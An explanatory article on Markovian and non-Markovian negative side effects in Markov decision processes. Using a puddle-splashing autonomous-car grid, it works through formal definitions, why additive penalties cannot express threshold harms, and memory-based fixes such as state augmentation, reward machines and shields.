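# Markovian and Non-Markovian Negative Side Effects in Sequential Decisions, with Examples from Autonomous Driving

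## What is a negative side effect, and what does "Markovian" mean?

An autonomous car that plans its route to save time may drive fast through a puddle and soak people on the pavement, even if it yields to pedestrians and obeys every traffic rule. Its planning model penalizes travel time but not splashing pedestrians, so driving fast through the puddle is the best plan under that model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, opens with this case. It calls the splash a negative side effect, which is an undesired effect of a system's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects.

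A side effect is *Markovian*, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, if one action in one situation is enough to tell that it has occurred. Other side effects are non-Markovian and can be identified only from the record of a whole drive. For example, a passenger may not mind one splash but still object to a car that splashes people at every corner. Whether a side effect is Markovian depends on how the model describes the situation.

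The survey's definition leaves one condition implicit. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) adds that the effect must be unmodelled, that is, absent from the model the system uses to plan. If a car's designers weigh comfort against travel time and accept a few hard stops, those stops are unpleasant, but they are not negative side effects because the model accounts for them. The splash meets the condition because the designers left it out of the model.

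A system can cause side effects even when it has the right goal. In the driving example, the passenger did ask for a quick arrival. The survey therefore separates side effects from value alignment, which concerns systems whose objectives conflict with human values, although according to the survey, misaligned systems are likely to cause more side effects than others. The survey also excludes breakdowns and deliberate attacks.

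### Why models leave the harm out

Designers usually make sure that a model contains what the task needs, but they leave out details that seem irrelevant. For someone building a navigation system, one such detail is where the water from a puddle lands.

Designers cannot include everything in a model because of two old problems in artificial intelligence. Nobody can list every condition under which an action works as expected (the qualification problem) or every indirect consequence of an action (the ramification problem). Even a nearly complete model might be too large to plan with. Testing in a simulator is of limited help because designers build the simulators too and may leave out the same things.

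Some gaps appear only when the setting changes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and according to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this hazard emerged only after the product had reached Asia. They also name users' preferences as a source of problems, and it may be the hardest to address. People and cultures differ on how much splashing is too much, so the designer can't specify a single limit.

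An agent's model can also include everything its own task requires but nothing about the joint effects of several agents' actions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with this case, where harm appears when the agents all act at once.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that a person who sets a goal for a model learned from data may know less about that model and about how the planner interprets goals, and may therefore leave more out of the goal. However, some learned models have a large vocabulary, which can at least represent side effects that the goal does not mention. A harm can thus be missing from a model either because the model cannot describe it or because the model describes the circumstances well but attaches no penalty to them.

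### A small road as a Markov decision process

The usual formal model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes its parts. A toy example is a road two lanes wide and four cells long. A car starts at the left end of the lower lane and has to reach the right end of the same lane. The third cell of that lane has a puddle with a pedestrian beside it.

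The *state*, s, is everything the model records about the present moment: the car's cell, its speed, whether the cell has a puddle and whether a pedestrian is near. An *action*, a, is a move in one of four directions, fast or slow. The modeller chooses how fine-grained the actions are. An exercise in the chapter uses driving as an example, with actions ranging from muscle twitches to choices of where to drive. The toy road's actions are near the coarse end of that range.

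The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a move ahead succeeds nine times in ten and the car otherwise slides into the other lane, T is 0.9 for the cell ahead and 0.1 for the cell alongside. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number received for taking action a in state s. Here it is always negative, −1 for a fast move and −2 for a slow one.

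A *policy*, π, assigns an action to every state or, more generally, a probability to every action in every state. A fixed list of moves would not work, because after one slide the car would make the remaining moves from the wrong cell. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the car follows a policy from start to goal.

That leaves the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

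V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If we ignore the slides and take γ = 0.99, driving straight ahead at speed takes three fast moves and has a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Slowing down for the one move that starts in the puddle raises the cost to 3.95. Swerving into the other lane and back takes five fast moves and has a cost of 4.90. A planner that minimises this cost therefore sends the car straight through the puddle at speed.

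### The Markov property

What makes such a process Markovian is a condition on the state. Once the present state and action are fixed, the earlier history must make no difference to the probabilities of the next state and the next reward. In symbols, with S, A and R for the state, action and reward at each time step:

P(Rₜ₊₁ = r, Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | S₀, A₀, R₁, …, Rₜ, Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(Rₜ₊₁ = r, Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

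The left-hand side conditions on everything since the start, the right-hand side only on the present.

*Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) shows that one counterexample is enough to refute the Markov property. A counterexample is a pair of histories that end in the same state and action but give different probabilities for what comes next. Suppose that puddles wet the brakes, and that a car with wet brakes slides three times in ten instead of one time in ten. Two cars are in the same dry cell at the same speed, but one has just come through a puddle. They have the same state in the model but different chances of sliding, so the description is not Markovian. If the designer adds "brakes wet" to the state, the description becomes Markovian again.

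The textbook chapter therefore treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. Szepesvári would not call a description that lacks the property a "state". The literature on side effects uses the word more loosely, because a description can have the property for one purpose and lack it for another.

### The 15 by 15 driving grid

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, a 2023 conference paper by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, uses a larger version of the toy road in its experiments. The car crosses a grid of 15 by 15 cells. A fast move has a cost of 1 and a slow move has a cost of 2. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a neighbouring cell. The state is the list ⟨x, y, speed, pedestrian, puddle⟩, where x and y give the car's position, and pedestrian and puddle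 are each true or false. This description includes no other traffic and does not represent pedestrians moving out of the way.

A drive from one corner to the opposite one takes at least 28 moves. The chance that 28 moves in a row succeed is about 5 per cent, so the car will nearly always leave its planned line, and the policy has to cover the cells where it ends up. The discount factor in this paper is 0.99. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a grid of the same size with the same costs in 2022, but with a discount factor of 0.95. A factor of 0.99 reduces the cost of the 28th move to about three quarters of its undiscounted value, while 0.95 reduces it to about one quarter.

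These numbers are why the fastest route causes splashes. Speed doesn't affect whether a move succeeds, and the car can change speed at will, so in every cell a slow move has a cost exactly 1 higher than a fast move and no benefit. An optimal policy for this model therefore never drives slowly, even in a puddle, and it steers around a puddle only if the detour has the same total cost. When Srivastava and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated drives with a policy that optimised only the task, the car drove fast through a puddle in every one.

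The state includes both puddles and pedestrians, so this model can describe a splash, but the reward does not depend on them. For a single splash, the fix is fairly simple in principle, because the reward can include a penalty for driving fast through a puddle near a pedestrian.

### Severity, avoidability and slack

*Severity* is how bad the side effect is. In the 2022 version of the grid, splashing carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Severity can extend to safety-critical failures, such as a car not detecting a construction worker's hand signals. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical, which is a sensible limit for a method that prioritizes the task over avoiding harm.

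A side effect is *avoidable* if some policy completes the task without ever causing it. In the driving grid, every splash is avoidable because the car can always slow down. The 2021 survey calls the side effects of driving through puddles unavoidable when every road to the destination has puddles, which is true only if the car cannot drive slowly.

*Slack* is the loss in task performance that the user accepts to avoid side effects. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced it into this line of work as the largest permitted deviation from the optimal policy for the task. If V\* is the best achievable value and ζ is the slack, a policy π is acceptable when V\* − V^π ≤ ζ. On the toy road, slowing down for the puddle lowers the value by 0.98 compared with driving straight through. This is acceptable with a slack of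 1 but not with a slack of 0.5, in which case the planner cannot rule out the splash.

### Markovian for the task, but not for the side effect

In the main example from Srivastava and colleagues, the passenger tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but objects if the car keeps soaking pedestrians. Suppose two cars are in the same cell, at the same speed, with the same puddle and a pedestrian nearby, but one has splashed nobody so far and the other has splashed people nine times. The state ⟨x, y, speed, pedestrian, puddle⟩ is Markovian for navigation, because both cars face the same odds and the same costs from here on. The passenger would judge the next splash differently in each car, since it would be the first in one and the tenth in the other, but the state doesn't record how many splashes have already happened.

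The number of past splashes doesn't affect when the car arrives, so the designer made no mistake by leaving it out of a model built for navigation. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* starts from the similar observation that the state in use often lacks the detail needed to specify safety constraints.

Machado's lecture slides on the Markov property say that a Markov state need not contain everything that would be useful to know, but must retain any useful information that was already available. In the driving grid, "useful" means useful for predicting the next cell and the next travel cost. A penalty on each fast move through a puddle would treat the first splash and the tenth alike, although the passenger reacts to them differently.

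## What makes a side effect depend on history?

The tenth splash is worse because of the nine before it. No single state and action include those earlier splashes, so a definition that covers this case has to apply to trajectories. The literature has two such definitions, from 2022 and 2023. They give the same result for most examples but handle chance, severity and unfinished drives differently.

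### Two formal definitions

In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect by means of a function N, which takes a trajectory τ and an environment e and gives a probability:

N(τ, e) ∈ [0, 1]

A negative side effect is an event that occurs with probability N(τ, e) when the system follows trajectory τ in environment e. The system may not have access to N. The trajectory can be as short as one state-action pair. The environment is a separate argument because whether the same actions soak someone can depend on the street. If there are several types of side effect, each type i has its own function Nᵢ.

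A side effect is Markovian under this definition if it appears immediately after an action in a state. The trajectory then has length one, τ = {(s, a)}, and N gives the probability that this action causes the effect. A second function gives the penalty, which also depends on the user's tolerance, so two passengers can assign different penalties to the same splash.

The definition does not specify how N for a long trajectory relates to N for its single steps. For the event "at least one splash", N for the trajectory can be calculated from N for its steps. If each fast move through a puddle hits somebody with probability 0.5, independently of the others, a drive with two such moves causes at least one splash with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For the event "the passenger has been through ten splashes", no such calculation is possible, because N is 0 for every trajectory of length one but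 1 for a drive with ten splashes.

Srivastava and colleagues start from finished drives instead. Their 2023 definition takes all complete trajectories, each of any finite length, and divides them into K categories that do not overlap:

Λ = λ₁ ∪ λ₂ ∪ … ∪ λ_K

Every complete trajectory belongs to exactly one category, generally that of the worst side effect in it. One category contains the trajectories without side effects, and the others might be "mild" and "severe". Here, a side effect is Markovian if it depends on a single state-action pair, and non-Markovian if the category may depend on the entire trajectory.

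Under the 2023 definition, the trajectory alone determines the category of side effect. Under the 2022 definition, a car can make the same moves through the same states twice but splash a pedestrian only once, perhaps because the pedestrian stepped back the other time. The 2023 definition puts both drives in the same category. The 2022 function also applies to part of a drive, such as its first five moves, whereas the 2023 categories apply only when the drive is over.

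Severity is a number in the 2022 version and a category in the 2023 version. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, whose definition is almost identical to that of Srivastava and colleagues, argues that categories are more practical because any numerical score is somewhat arbitrary, while an expert can say fairly easily whether a drive was mild or severe. Categories lose detail, however, so a drive with one severe side effect gets the same label as a drive with one severe and twenty mild ones.

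Such categories are too large to write out in full. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of driving fast through puddles at least k times. On a route with ten puddles and k = 3, 968 of the 1,024 combinations of fast and slow crossings belong to this category, not counting variations in the car's route between puddles.

Both definitions also limit the history to a single task, because a trajectory runs from the task's start to its end. Neither definition can express the complaint of a commuter who tolerates a splash on Monday but objects to one every working day, unless the designer treats the whole week as one task.

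The distinction between Markovian and non-Markovian side effects is easy to confuse with frequency, which is how often a side effect occurs. Plain splashes can be Markovian even if they are common, while a rare tenth splash can depend on the nine before it. Frequency is one of seven properties by which the 2021 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies side effects, and none of the seven covers dependence on history.

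### The puddle rule in two versions

Srivastava and colleagues give two versions of the driving example. In the Markovian version, each fast move through a puddle is judged on its own, as a mild side effect if nobody is nearby and a severe one if a pedestrian is. In the non-Markovian version, driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby counts as a mild side effect only if it makes up more than 25 per cent of the route. Driving fast through a puddle near a pedestrian is still severe.

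In one drive of 28 moves on the 15 by 15 grid, seven moves go fast through puddles with nobody near. Under the Markovian rule, each of the seven is a mild side effect. Under the non-Markovian rule there are no side effects, because such moves must make up more than 25 per cent of the drive, and seven out of 28 is exactly 25 per cent. If one more of the 28 moves were the same, the share would be 29 per cent and the whole drive would count as mild, even though the eighth crossing is no different from the other seven.

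The share also depends on the dry part of the route. If a detour lengthens the drive to 32 moves, eight fast crossings are again exactly a quarter, and the drive has no side effect. A car could therefore satisfy the rule by driving further while splashing just as much water. The rule for the box-pushing robot, the other test problem in the 2023 paper, does not have this loophole, because the size of the rug does not depend on how far the robot travels. The effect is mild if the robot dirties 1 to 25 per cent of the rug and severe if it dirties more.

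Under the driving rule, one fast move through a puddle near a pedestrian makes the whole drive severe, and a single state and action are enough to establish that it happened. The rule depends on history only for the mild category, which requires checking the rest of the drive.

This also doesn't match the 2023 paper's opening story, in which the passenger tolerates an occasional splash on pedestrians. Under the rule in the paper's experiments, a single fast crossing of a puddle near a pedestrian is severe, and occasional fast crossings are tolerated only when nobody is nearby. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), the master's thesis on the same method, suggests a reason to count crossings with nobody nearby as well, which is that driving fast through puddles can spoil the passenger's ride and damage the car.

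The mismatch affects what the driving test can show. Under the policy that optimises only the task, every simulated drive was classed as severe, so the 25 per cent limit never decided a drive's category. Box-pushing is the better test of history dependence because both of its harmful categories depend on a share of the rug.

The Markovian rule in the experiments is also simpler than the one in the worked example. According to Srivastava, it counts every fast crossing of a puddle as a side effect, with or without pedestrians, and the 2023 paper gives all these side effects the same severity.

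### Why a threshold cannot be an additive penalty

An additive penalty for a drive is the sum of the penalties for its state-action pairs. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for some trajectories cannot be written as such a sum, and that their method for learning from feedback does not cover those cases. An example with two puddles proves that such cases exist.

Suppose that a road has two puddles with a dry cell between them, that a pedestrian stands beside each puddle, and that every move succeeds. The car crosses each puddle fast or slow. It always crosses the dry cell fast, so the speed in the state is the same whenever it arrives at the second puddle. Let f₁ and s₁ be the penalties for crossing the first puddle fast and slow, and f₂ and s₂ those for the second. (A penalty in the dry cell could depend only on how the car left the first puddle, so it can be included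 in f₁ and s₁.) If the penalty is additive, then:

penalty(fast, fast) + penalty(slow, slow) = (f₁ + f₂) + (s₁ + s₂)

penalty(fast, slow) + penalty(slow, fast) = (f₁ + s₂) + (s₁ + f₂)

The right-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Under the rule "harm occurs at two splashes", with a penalty of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the first line gives 1 + 0 and the second gives 0 + 0, so no choice of f₁, s₁, f₂ and s₂ can produce this rule.

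The penalty at the second puddle has to depend on what happened at the first, for example through a splash counter added to the state. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies each penalty by a factor that depends on the time step. A higher threshold doesn't change it either. If harm occurs at five splashes, suppose the car crosses three other puddles fast in every case, and the same argument applies to the remaining two.

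The same equation applies to harm that grows gradually. If g(n) is the penalty for n splashes, additivity requires g(2) + g(0) = 2g(1), so the second splash must add as much as the first. This condition fails if each splash annoys a passenger more than the one before, even if the passenger has no sharp limit.

Even a penalty for "at least one splash" can't be written as a sum of separate penalties, because one splash and two splashes have the same penalty. This doesn't matter if the user wants no splashes at all, because the sum is zero exactly when no splash occurs. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* uses this fact in its grid experiments, where it handles Markovian side effects by requiring the sum to be zero.

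An additive penalty can still put the worst drive last. With a penalty of 1 per splash, the four drives on the two-puddle road get total penalties of 2, 1, 1 and 0. But this also ranks a drive with one splash below a drive with none, although the passenger considers both acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure. It has two states with two actions each, so there are four policies, and three of them are acceptable. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the bad one optimal too. But if the acceptable policies may differ in value, a reward can rank the bad one below all three.

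The difference affects what the car does. In the driving grid, a slow crossing gives the car 1 less reward than a fast one. If the penalty for every splash is less than 1, the car splashes at both puddles, and if it is more than 1, the car splashes at neither (ignoring the discount). No uniform penalty makes the car prefer splashing only once, which the passenger would have accepted. The designer could penalize splashing at only one puddle, but the choice between two identical splashes would be arbitrary.

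Additive penalties cannot express some patterns even when the patterns do not involve a number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under a Markovian reward, then a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is also optimal, because each action it takes is optimal in that state. The same problem arises for a car that should pass puddles always on the left or always on the right, so that cyclists behind it know what to expect.

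Abel and colleagues also consider orderings of trajectories. Severity categories give a similar ordering, with no side effects ranked best, then mild ones, then severe ones. Abel and colleagues prove that for some trajectory orderings, no Markovian reward produces the same ranking. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for a given environment and ordering, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. For a small model whose drives somebody has already ranked, a designer could therefore use the algorithm to check whether an additive penalty would suffice. The difficulty is providing the ranking, which is a much longer specification than a goal.

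### Averages and thresholds

It is tempting to conclude that any limit on repeated splashing depends on history. A limit on the *average* number of splashes per drive does not. Give every splash a penalty of 1 and everything else a penalty of 0. The expected total is

E[number of splashes] = P(splash at move 1) + P(splash at move 2) + …

and this holds even if one splash makes the next more likely. Each term concerns one move. The planner only has to keep the sum below a limit, which is the standard form of a constrained MDP.

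A policy that splashes exactly twice in every drive and one that splashes four times in half of its drives and never in the rest both average two splashes per drive, so either both satisfy a limit on the average or both violate it. If the passenger's threshold is three splashes, the first policy never reaches it, while the second reaches it in half of its drives.

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* replaces the usual constraint, E[Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, with E[C(τ)] ≤ d. In the usual constraint, c is a cost for each step and d is the limit on the expected total. In the replacement, C(τ) is 1 if the trajectory as a whole belongs to a harmful category and 0 otherwise, and d is the proportion of such trajectories that the user will tolerate. Both constraints average over trajectories, but the usual one adds up the costs of the steps in each trajectory,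 while the replacement assigns a single value to the whole trajectory.

A strict enough limit on the average number of splashes per drive can still enforce a threshold. Every drive with three or more splashes adds at least three to the total, so the share of such drives is at most a third of the average (Markov's inequality). An average of no more than 0.15 therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of drives reach three splashes. But that limit also rules out a car that splashes exactly once in every drive and so never reaches three.

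The appropriate limit depends on whose harm it represents. A threshold suits the passenger, who tolerates a little splashing before losing patience. The average is better for pedestrians, because the tenth person splashed gets as wet as the first. The 2023 paper opens with a story about the passenger's tolerance, and the 2022 definition ties the penalty to the user, so neither reflects the pedestrians' view of the harm.

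### Count, proportion, run and order

The table shows four common ways a side effect can depend on history, each with a driving example and a change to the drive that can reverse the judgement.

| Pattern | Driving example | A change that can reverse the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The car splashes pedestrians three or more times in a drive | One splash fewer, anywhere in the drive |
| Proportion | More than 25 per cent of the moves go fast through puddles | Extra moves on dry road |
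| Consecutive run | The car brakes hard at three junctions in a row and the passenger feels sick | One gentle stop in between |
| Order | The car drives through mud and then into a clean garage | The garage first, then the mud |

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* tests one side effect that depends on the total number of time steps in an undesirable state and another that depends on the number of consecutive steps, with the same thresholds for both. In a navigation task, an agent has to cross an area with a dirty zone. Fewer than two time steps in the zone are harmless, two or three are mild, and four or more are severe. In a heating task, one room turns out to be a server room that should stay below 21°C. One time step above that temperature is harmless, two or three consecutive steps are mild, and four or more consecutive steps are severe. Ten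 separate steps in the dirty zone are therefore severe, but ten separate steps above 21°C are harmless if the room cools down after each one.

A limit on a proportion is equivalent to a threshold on a running score. If each fast move through a puddle adds 3 points and every other move subtracts 1, the share of fast moves through puddles exceeds 25 per cent exactly when the final score is above zero. In 28 moves, for example, eight such moves give 24 − 20 = 4, while seven give 21 − 21 = 0.

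Because this score can fall as well as rise, a drive can go over the limit halfway through and be back under it by the end, so it can only be judged once it is over. With the other patterns, nothing later in the drive can undo the harm once the car has splashed people three times, braked hard at three junctions in a row or brought mud into the garage. The rug rule uses percentages, but it works like the counts because the dirty area can only grow.

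Rules can also combine patterns with single events. In the driving rule of Srivastava and colleagues, the severe category requires one event and the mild category requires a proportion.

### Harm that shows up later

Some harm has a single cause but takes time to appear. Srivastava's thesis mentions damage to a car that drives fast through puddles. Suppose one fast crossing lets water into a wheel bearing, and the bearing starts to grind twenty moves later. The crossing alone determines the damage, but the damage does not appear immediately after the action, so it falls outside the 2022 definition of "Markovian". The 2022 paper is deliberately limited to side effects that people experience at once.

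That definition ties what a harm depends on to when somebody notices it, but the two can vary independently. The passenger objects to the tenth splash immediately, though the objection depends on the whole drive. A single move ruins the bearing, but nobody discovers the damage until much later. If "Markovian" refers only to dependence, as the 2023 phrase "depend on a single state-action pair" suggests, the ruined bearing is a Markovian side effect with a delay. An additive penalty can represent it, because the designer can assign the penalty to the crossing that caused the damage. If the bearing fails only after the fifth crossing, however, the harm depends on the number of crossings and also appears late.

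Chance can also affect whether an action leads to harm. Water splashed from a puddle may freeze on the pavement overnight, and somebody may slip on it. If three in ten splashes lead to a fall and the penalty for a fall is 10, the designer can assign each splash an expected penalty of 3. The 2022 paper proposes the same treatment for states that represent several real situations with different severities. Under the 2023 definition, a fall that happens after the drive has ended belongs to no category unless the person labeling the drives waits until the next morning to do so.

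Delay mainly makes learning harder. The 2021 survey lists delayed feedback among the obstacles to learning about side effects. A passenger who hears the bearing grind at the twenty-fifth move, for example, doesn't know which of several crossings damaged it. *TraCeS* (2025) describes a method that estimates how much each time step contributed to a violation, using only accept-or-reject labels for whole trajectories or their opening parts. People can add these labels after deployment, once they discover a failure. The correct estimate assigns all of the harm to one step when it has a single cause. But if the harm occurs only at a threshold, no fixed share for each state-action pair can satisfy the two-puddle equation, so a splash's contribution has to depend on how many came before it.

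## How much memory would make the side effect Markovian again?

Suppose the designer of the driving grid adds the number of splashes so far to the state. A car that has splashed nobody is then in a different state from a car that has splashed people nine times, even if both are in the same cell at the same speed. The passenger's objection to the tenth splash now depends only on the present state and action, so the side effect has become Markovian, though only the state representation has changed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore call the harm non-Markovian "for its state representation".

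A state that contained the whole drive so far would make any such harm Markovian, but it would be useless for planning because, with eight possible moves per step, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ sequences of 28 moves. The practical problem is to find the smallest record that still makes the harm Markovian.

### A missing memory or a missing fact

A splash counter works only if the car can tell when it has splashed someone. In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. In their main driving tests, the model that learns the penalties received the car's speed and whether there was a puddle and a pedestrian. In a second set of tests, they withheld the information about the puddle and the pedestrian, leaving only the speed. For the box-pushing robot, they withheld the type of floor surface, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box.

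Steps with the same features in the learner's data could now have conflicting labels. A fast move had a penalty of 0 on dry road, 5 in a puddle and 10 in a puddle near a pedestrian, but the learner's data described all three only as "fast". Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the missing features impaired both learning and the avoidance of side effects.

Suppose that out of 100 labelled fast moves, 90 were on dry road, 6 went through puddles with nobody near, and 4 went through puddles near pedestrians. The average penalty is 0.7, and a model that minimises squared error predicts 0.7 for every fast move. Slowing down then appears equally useful everywhere, so the planner has no reason to use its slack at puddles rather than on dry road.

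To solve this problem, the car needs a sensor or a map that shows whether its current cell has a puddle. A record of past splashes doesn't contain that information. The puddles stay in place within any one grid, so the car's coordinates could have served as a map, but the learner did not receive those either.

Missing memory can also make rewards seem random. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) discusses an earlier system in which a separate monitor tracked the history and determined the reward. The agent could not observe the monitor's state, so the same action in the same state could bring different rewards. Agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively when Donnelly and colleagues let them observe the monitor's state.

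A designer can thus tell from conflicting labels that something is missing, but not whether it is a memory of earlier steps or a fact that was never recorded. Comparing whole drives can help, because if two recorded drives are identical at every step but have different labels, no memory built from those records can separate them. Either a fact is missing from the records or the harm is partly a matter of chance.

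An agent's memory can sometimes supply a fact that it can't currently observe. *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, uses a task with two keys, which may both be in the red room, both in the blue room or split between them. The agent sees only the room it is in. If it finds exactly one key in the red room, the other must be in the blue room, and remembering this gives the agent the same information as seeing the second key there.

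Toro Icarte and colleagues call a memory "perfect" if the present observation, the memory and the action together predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. They prove that a perfect memory with finitely many nodes exists if the agent can have only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state. In the driving example, a car that saw a pedestrian walk behind a parked van can remember her and slow down for the puddle beside the van, but memory doesn't help a car that arrived too late to see her.

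### From a formula about the past to a larger MDP

State augmentation means adding a record of the relevant past to the state. Doing this by hand takes some ingenuity, especially if the new state space has to be small. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives an algorithm that does it automatically. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. The method also covers penalties, which are negative rewards.

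The designer first describes the pattern in a logic of the past. The logic has operators for "previously" (at the last step), "once" (now or at some earlier step), "always so far" and "since". For a passenger who accepts one splash but not two, the formula is

splash ∧ previously once splash

where ∧ means "and". It is true whenever the car splashes somebody and has already done so before. The designer attaches a penalty to the formula, and the car incurs the penalty at every step at which the formula is true. (The 1996 paper attaches facts to states. A splash is a fact about a move, so under that scheme the state also has to record the last move.)

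A penalty on "once splash" would recur at every step from the first splash until the end of the drive, because the formula stays true, and this would give the car a reason to hurry. A penalty on "splash ∧ not previously once splash" would apply only at the first splash.

The algorithm then determines what the car has to store. "Once splash" is true now if there is a splash now, or if "once splash" was true one step ago. Bacchus and colleagues call moving a formula back one step like this *regression*. Because of it, the car can store one true-or-false variable, b, instead of the whole past. This variable starts as false and becomes true after the first splash.

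The states of the enlarged MDP are pairs (s, b). An action a takes the car from (s, b) to (s′, b′) with the original probability T(s, a, s′), where b′ is the updated value of b. The reward is the original travel reward, minus the penalty if b is true and the car splashes somebody again. This reward depends only on the current pair and action, so ordinary planning methods apply.

On the road with two puddles, suppose the penalty for a second splash is 2. The car then uses its one tolerated splash at the first puddle, driving through it fast, and drives slowly through the second. It does so because slowing down is worse by 1 at the first puddle but only by 0.98 at the second, which comes two steps later with γ at 0.99. A penalty that depends on b can thus produce a plan with exactly one splash, which no uniform penalty per splash could do.

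An optimal policy for the enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original problem. Each original trajectory corresponds to exactly one trajectory of pairs, because b has a fixed starting value and a fixed update rule. Under the same actions, the two trajectories have the same probability and the same reward at every step, so the corresponding policies have the same expected value. Because the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, it has an optimal policy that depends only on the present pair, and no policy for the original problem can do better, even one that depends on every earlier move. While driving, the car only has to update b after each step and look up the action for the present pair.

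For "at least three splashes", the algorithm needs three variables, which record whether the car has splashed people at least once, twice and three times. Three variables have eight combinations, but only four can occur, because a car with two splashes also has at least one. The algorithm starts from the initial states and adds only pairs that the car can reach, so it never creates the other four combinations.

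Bacchus and colleagues also show that if the formulas have a total length of L, each original state gets at most 2^L versions. The number is often much smaller, but some patterns need a lot of memory. To know at every step whether P was true exactly n steps ago, the car must remember the last n values of P, which have 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for n = 10. The paper describes a way to guarantee the smallest possible enlarged MDP, but finding the formulas to track can then take exponentially many iterations. The alternative is to build a larger MDP and then shrink it with a standard method for minimising automata.

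### Reward machines and temporal logic

A *reward machine* is a separate finite-state machine that stores the memory. It has a set of nodes U, a starting node, and a rule δ that gives the next node from the current node and the set of observed facts. It also assigns a reward to each transition. A labelling function L derives the facts, such as "puddle" and "high speed", from each step (s, a, s′). The facts therefore describe steps rather than states, which suits the driving example better.

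Combining the machine with the car's model gives the *product MDP*, whose states are pairs of an original state s and a node u:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

This is the enlarged MDP again, with the node in place of b. *RM-VLM* (2026) likewise explains that a reward that is non-Markovian over the original states is Markovian over the state-node pairs, because the nodes summarise the history.

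*Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a reward machine can represent a reward exactly when a finite set of regular expressions can describe the relevant differences between histories. Regular expressions describe the patterns that a machine with finitely many nodes can recognise. Such a machine can recognise "three or more splashes", but it can't keep an exact count with no upper limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines also cannot represent noisy rewards, because each transition has one fixed reward. If a fast crossing soaks somebody only half the time, a planner can use the expected penalty, but an algorithm that tries to infer the machine from observed penalties needs a type of machine whose transitions can give random rewards.

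The labelling function requires the designer to choose the facts in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes this requirement by giving the machine the state and attaching a condition to each transition. For a car, a condition might be "speed above 30 km/h and water deeper than two centimetres". A condition still cannot test for water if the state has no information about it.

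Designers can also write the pattern in a logic, usually linear temporal logic over finite traces, and let software construct the machine. This logic describes finite sequences, mostly with operators that refer to later steps, such as "next", "eventually" and "until". *DeepDFA* (2026) describes its use for history-dependent rewards, where tracking the machine's state removes the dependence on history.

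The older, backward-looking logic has a practical advantage. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) report in *Shielded FOND* that the two logics can express the same patterns over finite sequences. But when actions have several possible outcomes, the worst-case planning time is exponential for goals in the backward-looking logic and doubly exponential for goals in the forward-looking one.

### Shields for patterns known in advance

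A penalty discourages harm, but a designer who knows the harmful pattern can also forbid it. A *shield* is a rule that must hold after every step of a plan. Bonassi and colleagues write shields as formulas about the past. For example, one of their cleaning robots must be fully charged at least once in every four states, and another may not leave a room until it has cleaned the whole room.

They compare three ways to build such a rule into a planner, on 56 problems with a time limit of 15 minutes each. The first planner treated the rule as part of the final goal and solved 31 problems, because it kept searching from situations where the rule was already broken. The second abandoned a plan as soon as the plan broke the rule, and solved 52. The third looked one step ahead and excluded any action that could break the rule. It solved 47, fewer than the second, because the look-ahead added as many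 as 17,332 logical rules, while the second planner added about 41 on average.

The fastest method works for planning a route before departure, when the computer can discard a bad plan. A car that makes decisions while driving needs the look-ahead because it cannot undo a splash.

The rule "never a third splash" works well as a shield on the driving grid. After two splashes, the shield removes the fast moves through puddles near pedestrians, and the car can always drive slowly instead. The 25 per cent rule for puddles with nobody near does not work as a shield, because a drive can exceed the limit early and still meet it by the end. For example, a shield would forbid a fast first move through such a puddle, even though three more moves on dry road would make the drive acceptable.

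### What the memory costs on the grid

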